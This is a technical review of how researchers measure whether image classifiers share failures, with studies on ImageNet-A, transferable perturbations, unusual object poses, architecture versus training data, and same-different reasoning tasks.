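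They also require that accuracy be neither perfect nor at the level of guessing. When two networks are almost always wrong, the expected agreement is close to 1, so the formula divides by a number close to 0 and the result depends on a handful of images, even if the researchers test thousands. Suppose two networks are each right on only 10 of 1,000 images. By chance they would agree on 98.02% of the images. *κ* is −0.01 if they have no correct image in common, 0.09 if they have one, and 0.49 if they have five.

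Random poses are an even worse case because AlexNet and Inception-v3 also differ in accuracy. With accuracies of 0.33% for AlexNet and 3.09% for Inception-v3, *κ* could range only from about −0.01 to 0.19, reaching 0.19 if Inception-v3 correctly classified every pose that AlexNet did. Someone comparing 0.19 with the 0.793 for line drawings might conclude that the two networks fail in unrelated ways, even though their correct answers would overlap as much as possible. Milder rotations, on which both networks classify a reasonable share of objects correctly, would allow a wider range of *κ*.

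### Images selected because one network fails

Many test sets contain only images on which a particular network failed. This is practical when failures are rare. A researcher who wants 100 failures from a network that fails on 1% of images has to test it on about 10,000. But selecting images this way distorts any comparison between networks.

Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 300 of 1,000 perturbed images, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 300 images that A got wrong, A's error rate on them is 100% by construction, and B gets about 90 wrong, or 30%. B's error rate is also 30% on all 1,000 images, so this result doesn't show that A's failures transfer to B. Nor does the gap between the two networks show that B is far more robust, because choosing the images that B got wrong would have reversed the ranking.

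Error consistency does not solve this problem. If A gets every selected image wrong, the two networks agree only where B is also wrong, so the observed agreement equals B's error rate. The agreement expected by chance is also B's error rate, so *κ* is 0 even if B shares most of A's weaknesses. *κ* therefore has to be calculated on images chosen without looking at either network's answers.

#### ImageNet-A

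In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a widely applicable test of this kind from natural images. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, collected from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and a search engine. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each candidate photograph and discarded the photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one mistake could appear and checked the remaining photographs by hand.

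Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes, and the team kept 80. People could still recognise the objects, with an estimated accuracy of about 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it along with other networks. Some of the results, which date from 2021 or earlier, were:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
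|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Selection alone cannot explain these results. Ordinary classifiers are usually right on at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. If DenseNet-121's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, and the new photographs were otherwise no harder, its error rate on ImageNet-A would be at most about 10%. Its actual error rate was 97.8%, nearly 10 times as high. Transfer is not always this strong. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that text selected to fool one language model did not reliably fool a weaker one.

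The ratio of 10 is probably too high. The 90% comes from ImageNet's own photographs, which tend to be simple close-ups, while ImageNet-A's photographs came from other websites and may be harder for every classifier, even without the filter. A random sample of the downloaded photographs, checked by hand in the same way but without the ResNet-50 filter, would give a better base rate.

The selection also makes the ranking harder to interpret. Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base, which has a quite different architecture, did much better than ResNet-50, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better architectures are a promising route to robustness. Part of the difference could be due to the team choosing photographs that fooled ResNet-50. However, AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 did about as badly as the new ResNet-50, so the selection does not seem to have put ResNet-50 at a special disadvantage.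 A second dataset filtered with DeiT-base would show how much of DeiT-base's lead remains.

#### Keeping an unselected set and retraining the source network

The simplest way to avoid the selection effect is to choose the perturbed images before running any network on them, and to report each network's error rate on all of them as its base rate. Researchers can then calculate the transfer rate from the images the source network got wrong. If failures are too rare for this, researchers can search for them separately and use a random sample of perturbed images to estimate the base rate.

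A smaller alternative is to include images that the source network got right as well as images it got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues did this with EfficientNet. The other classifiers' accuracy was 80.0% on the images EfficientNet got right, which is a baseline for interpreting their 54.2% on the images it got wrong. Such a set shows whether failures overlap, but researchers cannot calculate a base rate from it unless they also know how often the source network fails on unselected images.

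Researchers can also estimate how much transfer to expect between very similar networks by retraining the source network's architecture on the same photographs from different random starting weights. If the retrained network gets most of the selected images right, the original failures were largely accidents of one training run, and there is little reason to expect them in other networks. The retrained network's error rate on these images serves as a practical ceiling for transfer.

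On ImageNet-A, the newly trained copy of ResNet-50 had an error rate of 97.8%, against 100% for the networks used to filter the photographs, so very few of the failures were specific to those networks. Discarding any photograph with more than 15% confidence in the correct label presumably helped, because it removed near misses that another training run might have got right. The copy's error rate is not a strict ceiling, since AlexNet's was slightly higher, at 98.2%, probably because AlexNet is a weaker classifier in general. The copy is therefore most useful as a comparison for networks with a similar base rate.

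### Testing every network against every other

A study with only one source network cannot show whether its result depends on the choice of network. Researchers can check this by using each network in turn as the source and testing its failures on all the others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured transfer between six ImageNet classifiers. They computed a separate pattern for each network and added each pattern to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Each row below shows the network they computed the pattern for, and each column shows the network they tested. The figures are the percentages of photographs whose predicted label changed.

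| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

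These patterns are computed rather than hand-made. The percentages cover all the photographs and count any change of label, even from one wrong label to another, so they are not *Q/P* transfer rates. But the table illustrates what a test with only one source network would have missed.

Measured transfer depended heavily on which network was used to make the pattern. GoogLeNet's pattern changed an average of 43% of the other networks' labels, while VGG-16's changed 62%. Transfer between the same two networks also differed by direction. VGG-16's pattern changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet's changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's. Transfer was strongest between closely related networks, at over 73% in both directions for VGG-16 and VGG-19, so a study that used only those two would have made the patterns look more general than they are.

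The diagonal, where each network is tested on its own pattern, shows how vulnerable each one is to begin with. VGG-F's own pattern changed 93.7% of its labels, and GoogLeNet's own pattern changed 78.9%. VGG-19's pattern changed more of VGG-F's labels (64.0%) than of GoogLeNet's (53.6%), but it was equally effective on both as a share of the diagonal figures, at 68%. Gu and colleagues describe a related measure, which divides the change that the source network's pattern produces in the target network's output by the change that the target network's own pattern produces.

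Transfer rates can also change with the strength of the perturbation. *Almost for Free* (2026) tests small image filters, each optimised to fool one of three networks, and reports each filter's success on the other networks as a percentage of its success on the network it was optimised for. With a strong filter, transfer was 102% from VGG to ResNet and 93% from ResNet to VGG. With a weaker filter, it was still 98% from VGG to ResNet but fell to 50% from ResNet to VGG.

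For hand-made perturbations such as rotations, this kind of table takes little extra work. Every network classifies the same unselected set of rotated objects once, which is enough to compute every base rate, transfer rate and *κ*. The diagonal should show transfer from each network to a retrained copy of itself, because a network always fails on its own failures and the entry would otherwise be 100%.

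## Does the failure come from the architecture or from the training data?

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so their shared failures on strange poses could come from their convolutional architecture or from the training photographs. Convolutional networks pass small filters over the picture and combine neighbouring pixels first. Testing a fourth convolutional network trained on ImageNet would not show which explanation is right, because it should fail under either one.

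Researchers have to change either the architecture or the training data and hold the other fixed to separate their effects. If very different architectures are trained on the same photographs and fail about equally often, the choice among them matters little. If one architecture fails much less after training on different photographs, the data matter. The best design is to train every architecture on every dataset, because this also shows whether changing the architecture helps only with certain data.

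In practice, a laboratory that can collect 300 million photographs usually also trains a larger network by a newer method, so an improvement could come from the network's size or the training method rather than the data.

### Thirty-eight networks and six sizes of training set

The 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested, all from 2022 or earlier, cover much of this grid, though unevenly. Besides convolutional networks, they include vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across them. They also include MLP-Mixers, which combine patches with simpler layers, and a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. The training sets range from about a million pictures to 3.6 billion.

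| Training pictures | Networks | Accuracy in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1 million | ResNet, ViT, DeiT, ConViT, MLP-Mixer, SimCLR | Low, and close together |
| Full ImageNet collection, 14 million | BiT, BEiT, Swin, ConvNeXt, larger-data ViT | Higher |
| JFT, 300 million | EfficientNet trained by the Noisy Student method | Highest for the larger of the two networks |
| Instagram, 3.6 billion | SWAG | Among the highest |
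| Pictures with captions, 400 million | CLIP | Lower than the amount of data would suggest |

Two other networks were trained on 64 million pictures. The networks in the first row of the table were all trained on the same data. They include four kinds of architecture and one network, SimCLR, that was trained mostly without labels, yet their accuracies were close together. Abbas and Deny conclude that architecture and training objective had little effect on the weakness, while very large training sets had a large effect. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on the 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. So convolution does not by itself prevent a network from recognising most overturned objects.

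The evidence that training data made the difference is less clear. EfficientNet-B7 was trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2, using the same method, but it has 66 million parameters instead of 480 million. It performed only about as well as many networks trained on 14 million images. A very large training set therefore seems to help much more when the network is large enough to use it.

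The SWAG networks had 12 times as many training pictures as EfficientNet-L2 but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny point to a difference in training method. Noisy Student randomly rotated and sheared the training pictures, whereas SWAG's training only cropped and flipped them. The two EfficientNets were very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less so when the object turned in three dimensions, which can reveal parts that rotating a flat photograph cannot, such as the underside of a bus.

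A cleaner test would compare two versions of one architecture trained on different data. The collection includes two versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, one trained on 1 million pictures and the other on 14 million. But the version trained on more pictures also received larger input pictures, 384 pixels across instead of 224, so even this pair does not isolate the effect of the training data.

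CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, is the main exception to the benefit of more data. Of the networks with very large training sets, it was also the only one not trained further on ImageNet's labels. Its users supply the possible labels as sentences, such as "a photo of a tank". When Abbas and Deny used 12 sentences that mentioned rotation, with words such as "flipped" and "upside-down", CLIP's accuracy in unusual poses rose slightly, but its accuracy on upright objects fell below what it was with a set of 80 general sentences. So some of its failures depended on how the labels were worded, which neither the architecture nor the training pictures determine.

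#### Similar drops, different use of the background

Networks with similar weaknesses can still use the background differently. Abbas and Deny rotated objects in the image plane, either leaving the background upright or rotating it too. Most of the weaker networks did better with the upright background, while the best networks did better when the background rotated with the object. The best networks' accuracy on unusual poses also rose when a plain grey background replaced the scene. They infer that an upright background provides useful clues for weaker networks, while the mismatch between object and background lowers the best networks' accuracy. Part of the drop measured on a natural background may therefore come from this mismatch, and that part varies with the network.

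Rotating an object and shrinking it seem to cause largely separate failures. For most networks, accuracy with both changes was close to the product of the accuracies with each change alone. For example, a network that correctly named 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones would name about 56% of objects that were both rotated and shrunken. Even EfficientNet-L2, the best of the 38 networks, reached only about 75% with both changes, so more data had reduced the weakness without removing it.

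#### The smaller drop on filmed objects

Abbas and Deny measured the 5.2-point drop on CO3D, the videos of everyday objects, using 1,000 frames for each of 10 categories, including toasters, bananas, bicycles and parking meters. They compared these frames with ordinary photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in the same way as ImageNet's. This avoids giving networks credit for familiarity with ImageNet itself, on which accuracy was 10.4 points higher. Four networks trained on very large datasets, including two versions of CLIP, did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2.

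CLIP's errors seem to come more from extreme poses than from the use of rendered images. Its two better versions were about as accurate on near-upright renders as on ImageNet, and their accuracy fell only when the objects were rotated further from upright.

The 5.2-point figure is weak evidence about overturned objects, however, because the filmed objects usually stayed upright while the camera circled them. Abbas and Deny left this kind of turn out of their truck renders because it did not produce the unusual poses they wanted. The two tests also share only about two kinds of object, benches and bicycles. The results on filmed objects therefore don't show whether the 29.5-point drop on renders would appear in photographs of objects lying on their sides or roofs.

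Abbas and Deny's results apply to image classifiers available in 2022 and to 17 rendered objects, mostly vehicles and furniture. They do not show why very large training sets help. Such sets might contain more overturned vehicles, or they might improve recognition in general. To find out, researchers would have to count the unusual poses in the training pictures, or remove the pictures that show them and retrain the classifiers.

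### ConvNeXt and Swin, matched in size

Newer networks often differ from older ones in many ways besides their type of layer. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by comparing Swin, a transformer, with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose designers had brought its layout and training close to those of transformers. The study used five pairs of networks. In each pair, the two networks had almost the same number of parameters, the same training data and ImageNet accuracies within 0.9 points of each other. Three pairs were trained on ImageNet alone, and two were first trained on the full 14-million-picture collection.

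They rendered 272,000 pictures of 92 household object models in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. In separate sets of pictures, they turned the object about its vertical axis, moved the camera around or above it, shrank the object, or slid another object in front of it. Everything else in the kitchen stayed the same.

#### The proportion of conserved correct predictions

A network that copes badly with rendered kitchens would score low whatever the pose. Ruiz and colleagues therefore started from the scenes each network named correctly in the reference condition and measured how many it still named correctly after the change:

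*C = (scenes right before and after the change) / (scenes right before the change)*

They call this the proportion of correct conserved predictions. In the earlier example of 100 objects, the classifier correctly named 90 when they were upright, and it still named 57 of those correctly when they were upside down, so *C* is 57/90, or about 63%. Unlike the paired effect, *C* leaves out the 3 objects that the classifier named correctly only when they were upside down.

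An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five most probable ones. The kitchen contained other objects with ImageNet labels, so a network might reasonably rank "dining table" first while also recognising the cup on it. This makes the test more lenient than tests that count only the top label.

A drawback of this measure is that it scores each network on a different set of scenes, and a weak network may be scored only on the easy ones. Suppose network A names 90 of 100 objects correctly in the reference condition and keeps 60 of them after the change, while network B names 60 and keeps 45. A scores 67% and B scores 75%, so B looks more robust. But if A's 90 objects include all 60 of B's, and A keeps 50 of those, A scores 83% on them. Comparing two networks only on scenes that both named correctly in the reference condition avoids this problem.

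The distortion is probably small for the largest pair. With objects at full size, ConvNeXt had the right label among its top five for 93.8% of pictures and Swin for 90.5%, so both networks succeeded on at least 84% of the pictures. The additional pictures on which ConvNeXt succeeded were probably harder than average, which would lower its score. The measure is therefore unlikely to explain ConvNeXt's advantages, but it might explain a slight advantage for Swin.

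#### Which did better on what

| Change | Result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera raised above the object | ConvNeXt better | At lower camera angles, ConvNeXt-Small dropped sharply |
| Camera circling the object | ConvNeXt better | One ConvNeXt fell slightly behind at 150° to 180° |
| Object turned about its vertical axis | ConvNeXt better on average, by less | Some small ConvNeXts dropped at 180° after extra training on the objects |
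| Object made smaller | ConvNeXt much better in three of five pairs | The other two pairs were close, with Swin slightly ahead on very small objects |
| Object partly hidden | Swin slightly better, most clearly when the object was most covered | Nearly equal for many positions |

Moving the camera around an object also changes the lighting on its visible side, while turning the object in front of a fixed camera keeps the lighting the same. ConvNeXt's lead was smaller in the fixed-camera test, so Ruiz and colleagues suggest that its lead in the moving-camera test came partly from handling lighting changes better.

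The result for hidden objects corrects an earlier conclusion about architecture. A previous group had removed random patches from photographs and found that older convolutional networks lost half their accuracy with about 10% of the picture missing, and nearly all their accuracy with 40% missing. Transformers held up much better. When Ruiz and colleagues repeated the test, the convolutional network ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even with half the picture missing. The transformer Swin was only slightly better up to that point, but clearly better beyond it. Convolution therefore cannot explain the collapse of the older networks, and something else about their design or training must have contributed.

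Swin's remaining advantage over ConvNeXt is uncertain for partly hidden 3D objects. In a supplement, Ruiz and colleagues report that Swin V2, a later version, handled these objects almost exactly as Swin did, but less robustly than ConvNeXt. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with a lead for Swin. The test with missing patches, which used real photographs, gives firmer evidence that the two networks differ.

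#### Architecture and data in one grid

The middle-sized "Base" networks cover every combination of two architectures and two training sets. The figures below show the percentage of all the kitchen pictures for which the right label was among the network's top five predictions.

| | ImageNet only | 14 million pictures first | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 50.2 | 58.9 | 8.7 |
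| Swin-Base | 45.2 | 56.6 | 11.4 |
| ConvNeXt's lead | 5.0 | 2.3 | |

Adding data helped both networks more than changing the architecture did. ConvNeXt's lead does not reliably shrink as the data grow, because it seems to shrink in the table but widens from 0.8 to 2.5 points when only the top answer counts. The figures are not paired effects, and they combine pose with every other change and with the difficulty of recognising rendered objects at all. However, Ruiz and colleagues also found that *C* generally rose with more data and with larger networks.

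These results are consistent with Abbas and Deny's conclusion that data matter a good deal, and they also show that architecture makes a measurable difference when other things are nearly equal. They do not support a general claim about convolutional networks and transformers, because Swin and ConvNeXt are one design of each type. None of the objects lay upside down. Turning an orange, a plate or a vase about its vertical axis changes its appearance very little, so an average over such objects probably understates the effect of pose on more irregular shapes.

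### Training on every view equally often

If networks fail on unusual poses because photographs rarely show them, training on all poses equally often should help. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested which failures remain after such training. They rendered about half a million training pictures of 3D models from 11 categories, with 40 models per category and 1,000 pictures of each model. They drew the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view at random from fixed ranges, and did the same for one to four coloured lights. All objects had the same plain material and background, so neither colour nor setting could reveal the category.

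The researchers trained seven networks on these pictures and tested them on new pictures drawn in the same way. They then searched for failures near pictures that a network had classified correctly. In each round, the search tried several camera settings close to the current one and centred the next round on those that gave the network the least confidence in the correct label. It stopped when the network made an error or after 15 rounds. A separate search changed the lights instead of the camera.

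| Network | Accuracy on new views (%) | Failure found by moving the camera (%) | Failure found by changing the lights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, trained on other pictures first | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 40 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 25 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 55 |

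For ResNet-18, the average change in camera position that caused a failure was only 1.83% of the available range. Even the anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks, designed to give stable answers when an object moves sideways in the picture, failed after small changes of viewpoint.

#### What this does to the explanation from biased photographs

The training set was designed so that no view was rarer than any other, so a shortage of unusual views cannot explain these failures. A small change of viewpoint can therefore cause an error even when the training images are not biased toward certain views. Collecting more photographs of overturned buses would not necessarily make a classifier reliable at every angle.

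But the same experiment gives some support to the training-data explanation. When Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified pictures, they saw no clear clustering at particular positions or in upside-down views. Networks trained on ordinary photographs, by contrast, are clearly worse at some angles than at others. Sampling views evenly during training seems to have removed most of the extra difficulty of unusual poses, though errors remained across all poses. The comparison is loose because the researchers judged the plots by eye and did not train the same networks on a deliberately biased set of the same objects.

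The high failure rates should also be compared with the networks' ordinary error rates. ResNet-18 misclassified 25% of new pictures before any search. If its errors were independent, checking five other views would find at least one error about 76% of the time. Neighbouring views are not independent, but a search of up to 15 rounds can be expected to find many errors in a network that is wrong a quarter of the time. In the table, the networks with the lowest accuracy also had the most failures nearby. It would be more surprising if a network with 99% accuracy over all views still had an error close to almost every correct picture.

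Madan and colleagues found something similar, but only with points described by lists of numbers instead of pictures. They trained small networks to separate two groups of points whose values lay in ranges that did not overlap. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but until the training set became very large, the search found a misclassified point near almost every correctly classified one. Points with 100 numbers required almost 100 times as much training data as points with 20. With 500 numbers, even 10 million training points were not enough. The researchers attribute the errors to a slightly misplaced boundary between the groups, since few training points fall close to it.

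#### Differences between training runs

In the experiment with numbers, failures also depended on the network's random starting weights, which are part of neither the architecture nor the data. Madan and colleagues took a network that was robust to their search and retrained it, changing one thing at a time. The search succeeded for only 8% of points with newly drawn training data and 22% with different randomness during training. With the same data but different random starting weights, it succeeded for 99%. For pictures, researchers who compare only one trained copy of each network could therefore mistake an effect of the starting weights for an effect of architecture. Retraining each network several times would show how large the effect of the starting weights is.

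In the table of seven networks, transformers did worse than convolutional networks on the same renders. This looks like an effect of architecture and contrasts with Abbas and Deny's cluster of ImageNet networks. But half a million pictures may be too few for these transformers, and the researchers trained them in smaller batches than the convolutional networks. The two ResNet-18s have the same architecture, but the one trained earlier on other pictures failed 58% of the time, compared with 71% for the other, with almost the same accuracy. Each rate is based on about 200 starting pictures, so the difference is probably not just sampling error, but it could still depend on the starting weights.

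Madan and colleagues also looked for failures near ImageNet photographs, using software that estimates how a photographed scene would look from a slightly different position. They found some for another ResNet-18 and for CLIP. They left out pictures that the software had blurred, and they give examples but no failure rates. The examples show that such failures exist near some photographs, but not how common they are or whether a camera moved to the same position would have recorded the same picture.

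### Questions about rearranged scenes

Separating the effects of architecture and training data is also a problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. CLEVR is a synthetic test that has questions about the number, properties and positions of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders in a scene. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained an opponent to rearrange the objects so that a model would answer wrongly.

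The opponent could move objects on a 7 by 7 grid but could not alter them. A program computed the true answer for every new scene and rejected the scene if the answer had changed. Another check kept objects apart, inside the original boundaries and visible enough. A wrong answer after the move was therefore a failure by the model, unless the new picture was too hard to read. In a small test with 20 examples, when the answer had stayed the same, people recognised this 91% of the time, so the rearranged scenes were usually readable.

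The researchers trained a separate opponent against each of seven models. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers when each opponent concentrated on 10 questions. The last column shows the percentage for random rearrangements that passed the same checks, with up to 5,000 tries per question.

| Model | Original scenes | Trained opponent | Random rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
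| FiLM | 96.2 | 84.0 | 95.8 |
| Relation Network | 93.2 | 80.5 | 92.7 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 96.7 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.7 |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8 | 89.3 | 96.5 |

Opponents found object arrangements that fooled each of the seven models, but random rearrangement lowered accuracy by about half a point at most. These results therefore give no reason to think that moving the objects usually confuses the models. The attacks also became less effective when a single opponent had to handle more questions. With 1,000 questions, the models lost about 1% to 3% of their original accuracy.

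Some differences between models seem to come from their design. IEP and TbD both learn to turn a question into a short program of steps, and both received the correct programs during training, yet IEP lost 12.6 points against its opponent and TbD only 5.1. The State-Input Transformer received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture, so its 7.5-point loss could not come from misreading pixels. However, the size of each drop also depends on how well the opponent's training went, so it is not a pure measure of the model's weakness.

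Mouselinos and colleagues also examined how much of the problem more complete data could solve. They generated all 2,401 possible arrangements of two objects on the grid, then every arrangement of three objects, and of four objects with one held in place. They trained Relation Networks, FiLM and TbD on part of each set and tested them on the rest. The models needed more training examples as the scenes gained objects and the questions required more steps. All three behaved similarly, which suggests that the failures come more from the coverage of the data than from the choice among these architectures. Separately, adding scenes made by the opponent to a Relation Network's training data made it only slightly more robust.

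All seven models learnt from CLEVR, so their shared susceptibility cannot show whether models trained on other data would fail in the same way. The comparison also shows transfer only at the factor level, because each opponent looked for scenes that fooled its own model, and the reported results do not include tests of those scenes on the other models.

### Image parts chosen to mislead

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied failures by examining the units inside a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and airports. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, they looked for a combination of visible things that matched the parts of a picture where the unit was most active. One unit, for example, responded to water or a river that was not blue. An earlier method had labelled another unit a bullring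 detector, but the fuller description covered sports fields in general, except football fields.

The network's final layer gives each unit a positive or negative weight for every scene label. From these weights and the units' descriptions, a person can predict which object, pasted into a photograph, should push the network towards a particular wrong label. Mu and Andreas call the edited photographs "copy-paste" examples, and they tried them on several networks. These perturbations are hand-made, because a person can say in advance what to add and why it should mislead the network.

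Because the prediction comes from one network's units, the pasted object might mislead that network only because of something peculiar to it. If the object also misleads a second network, the two have probably learnt a similar association, for instance between a kind of water and a kind of place. But a second network trained on the same scene photographs could have learnt the association from them, whatever its architecture. A version of ResNet-18 trained on different photographs would be a better test of the data's role. The training data may also affect how easily pasted words mislead a network.

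The descriptions are also rough. Mu and Andreas scored each one by dividing the area where the unit's activity and the description overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect match would score 1. The average was 0.059 for descriptions with one concept and 0.099 for combinations of up to ten. Of 128 units they inspected by hand, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A copy-paste example could therefore fail just because the description was wrong, and even a successful one shows only that a particular failure exists.

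### Multimodal models whose training data are unknown

The studies above date from 2020 to 2022, and newer models that handle both images and text have changed the range of results. In 2024 tests by Ollikka and colleagues, the Gemini models and Claude 3 Opus differed widely on rotated objects. They probably also differ in architecture, training data and training method. Because Gemini's training data is largely undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell which of these differences explains its success.

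More recent scores also do not show whether the failures come from architecture or training data. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests models on visual illusions and anomalies, not specifically on pose. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.2%, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini with 55.2%. Random choice would give 29.1%. In a "blind" condition, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 39.6% and scored 88.0% in one of the six categories, so some questions can apparently be answered without looking at the image. In that same category, Gemini 3 Pro scored either 69.9% or 99.4%, depending on how the answers were marked. A gap between two such models can therefore reflect guessable questions or the marking method rather than a difference in architecture or training data.

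## Which reported failures changed when the network or the stimuli changed?

Several times, researchers have reported that image-recognition networks cannot do something, and another group has then built a network that can. The original report may still be correct. A failed replication, in which a second group uses the same kind of network and pictures but does not find the failure, casts doubt on the original measurement. If the failure recurs under the original conditions and disappears only under others, the measurement stands, but the claim based on it must be narrowed. A failure can also depend on how researchers measure it, even when they test the same network.

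Two failures have been retested enough to tell these outcomes apart: difficulty judging whether two drawn shapes are the same, and a tendency to recognise objects by texture more than by shape.

### Judging whether two shapes are the same

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, or SVRT, is a set of 23 problems that use simple closed outlines drawn in black on white. In each problem, a rule divides the pictures into two groups, and the network has to learn to sort new pictures into those groups. In problem 1, the rule is whether two shapes are identical apart from their position. In problem 9, it is whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

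Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks from scratch on each problem, using a million pictures per problem. The networks were small, with two, four or six convolutional layers. Even the best network did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial arrangement. On problems 7 and 20, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Problem 20 asks whether one shape is the mirror image of the other, and people learn it from about six examples on average.

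The SVRT problems also differ in how their pictures look, which might explain why some are harder. The same team therefore used one set of pictures for two tasks in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018). Each picture showed small square patterns of random light and dark pixels. One copy of the network had to tell whether two patterns were identical, and another had to tell whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The team trained each network on 20 million pictures and repeated the training ten times with different starting weights.

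The network learnt the spatial task in every run. On the sameness task, more than half the runs never did better than chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide. Enlarging the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels across made no significant difference, although it raised the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion. The network was therefore probably not memorising individual patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggest that it learnt templates that subtract one part of the picture from another. The network would need a separate template for each relative position of the two patterns, and larger pictures allow many more positions.

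Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from one layer to the next, struggle to learn sameness, and suggested that feedback processes such as attention and working memory may be necessary. In support, they found that the task became easy for a network that received the two objects through separate channels.

#### A larger network

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the SVRT test with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is also feedforward. They started from a copy already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 28,000 pictures per problem. Its accuracy was above 90% on all 23 problems. A 2019 study described in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* had already reported accuracy above 95% on four of them, including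 problem 20, but with 400,000 pictures.

These results show that a network can solve the SVRT's sameness problems without feedback. Funke and colleagues point out that the earlier success of a network with attention showed that attention helps but not that it is necessary.

It is less clear which change caused the improvement. A larger training set cannot explain it, because Kim and colleagues had used far more pictures. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* attributes the improvement to depth, because ResNets exceed 99% on problem 1 while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. But the connections between a ResNet's layers also differ from AlexNet's. Pretraining on ImageNet mattered too. When Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch, its accuracy fell only slightly on all but one of the spatial problems, but fell further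 on the sameness problems. The sameness problems were also the harder ones when they used only 1,000 training pictures. So the difference between the two kinds of problem had shrunk but not disappeared.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason for caution about high scores. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right on 99.95% of new pictures drawn in the same way, but its accuracy fell almost to chance with some other line widths and colours. People were right 90.5% of the time with white lines, about the same as with black ones, so the altered pictures could still be read. The SVRT experiment did not test for such a drop, because its test pictures came from the same drawing program as its training pictures.

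#### New kinds of drawing

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained ResNet-50 on problem 1 and tested it on nine new kinds of drawing that followed the same rule. Changing the colour of the lines or filling in the shapes is a hand-made perturbation that leaves the right answer unchanged.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher "same" score to a randomly chosen picture of identical shapes than to a randomly chosen picture of different shapes. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the score threshold for answering "same", so a badly placed threshold cannot lower it.

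| Drawings | AUC of the best ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|
| Original SVRT shapes | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker lines, scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Randomly coloured lines, filled shapes, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

The network did best on the drawings that most resembled its training pictures. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern, so adding layers did not solve the problem.

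Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten kinds of drawing and tested them on four new kinds: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. AUC reached 0.7 to 0.8 for rectangles and was lower for the other three. The networks mostly erred by calling different shapes the same. Yet even in the new drawings, the same networks could tell almost perfectly whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. They could evidently locate the shapes, so their difficulty was in comparing them.

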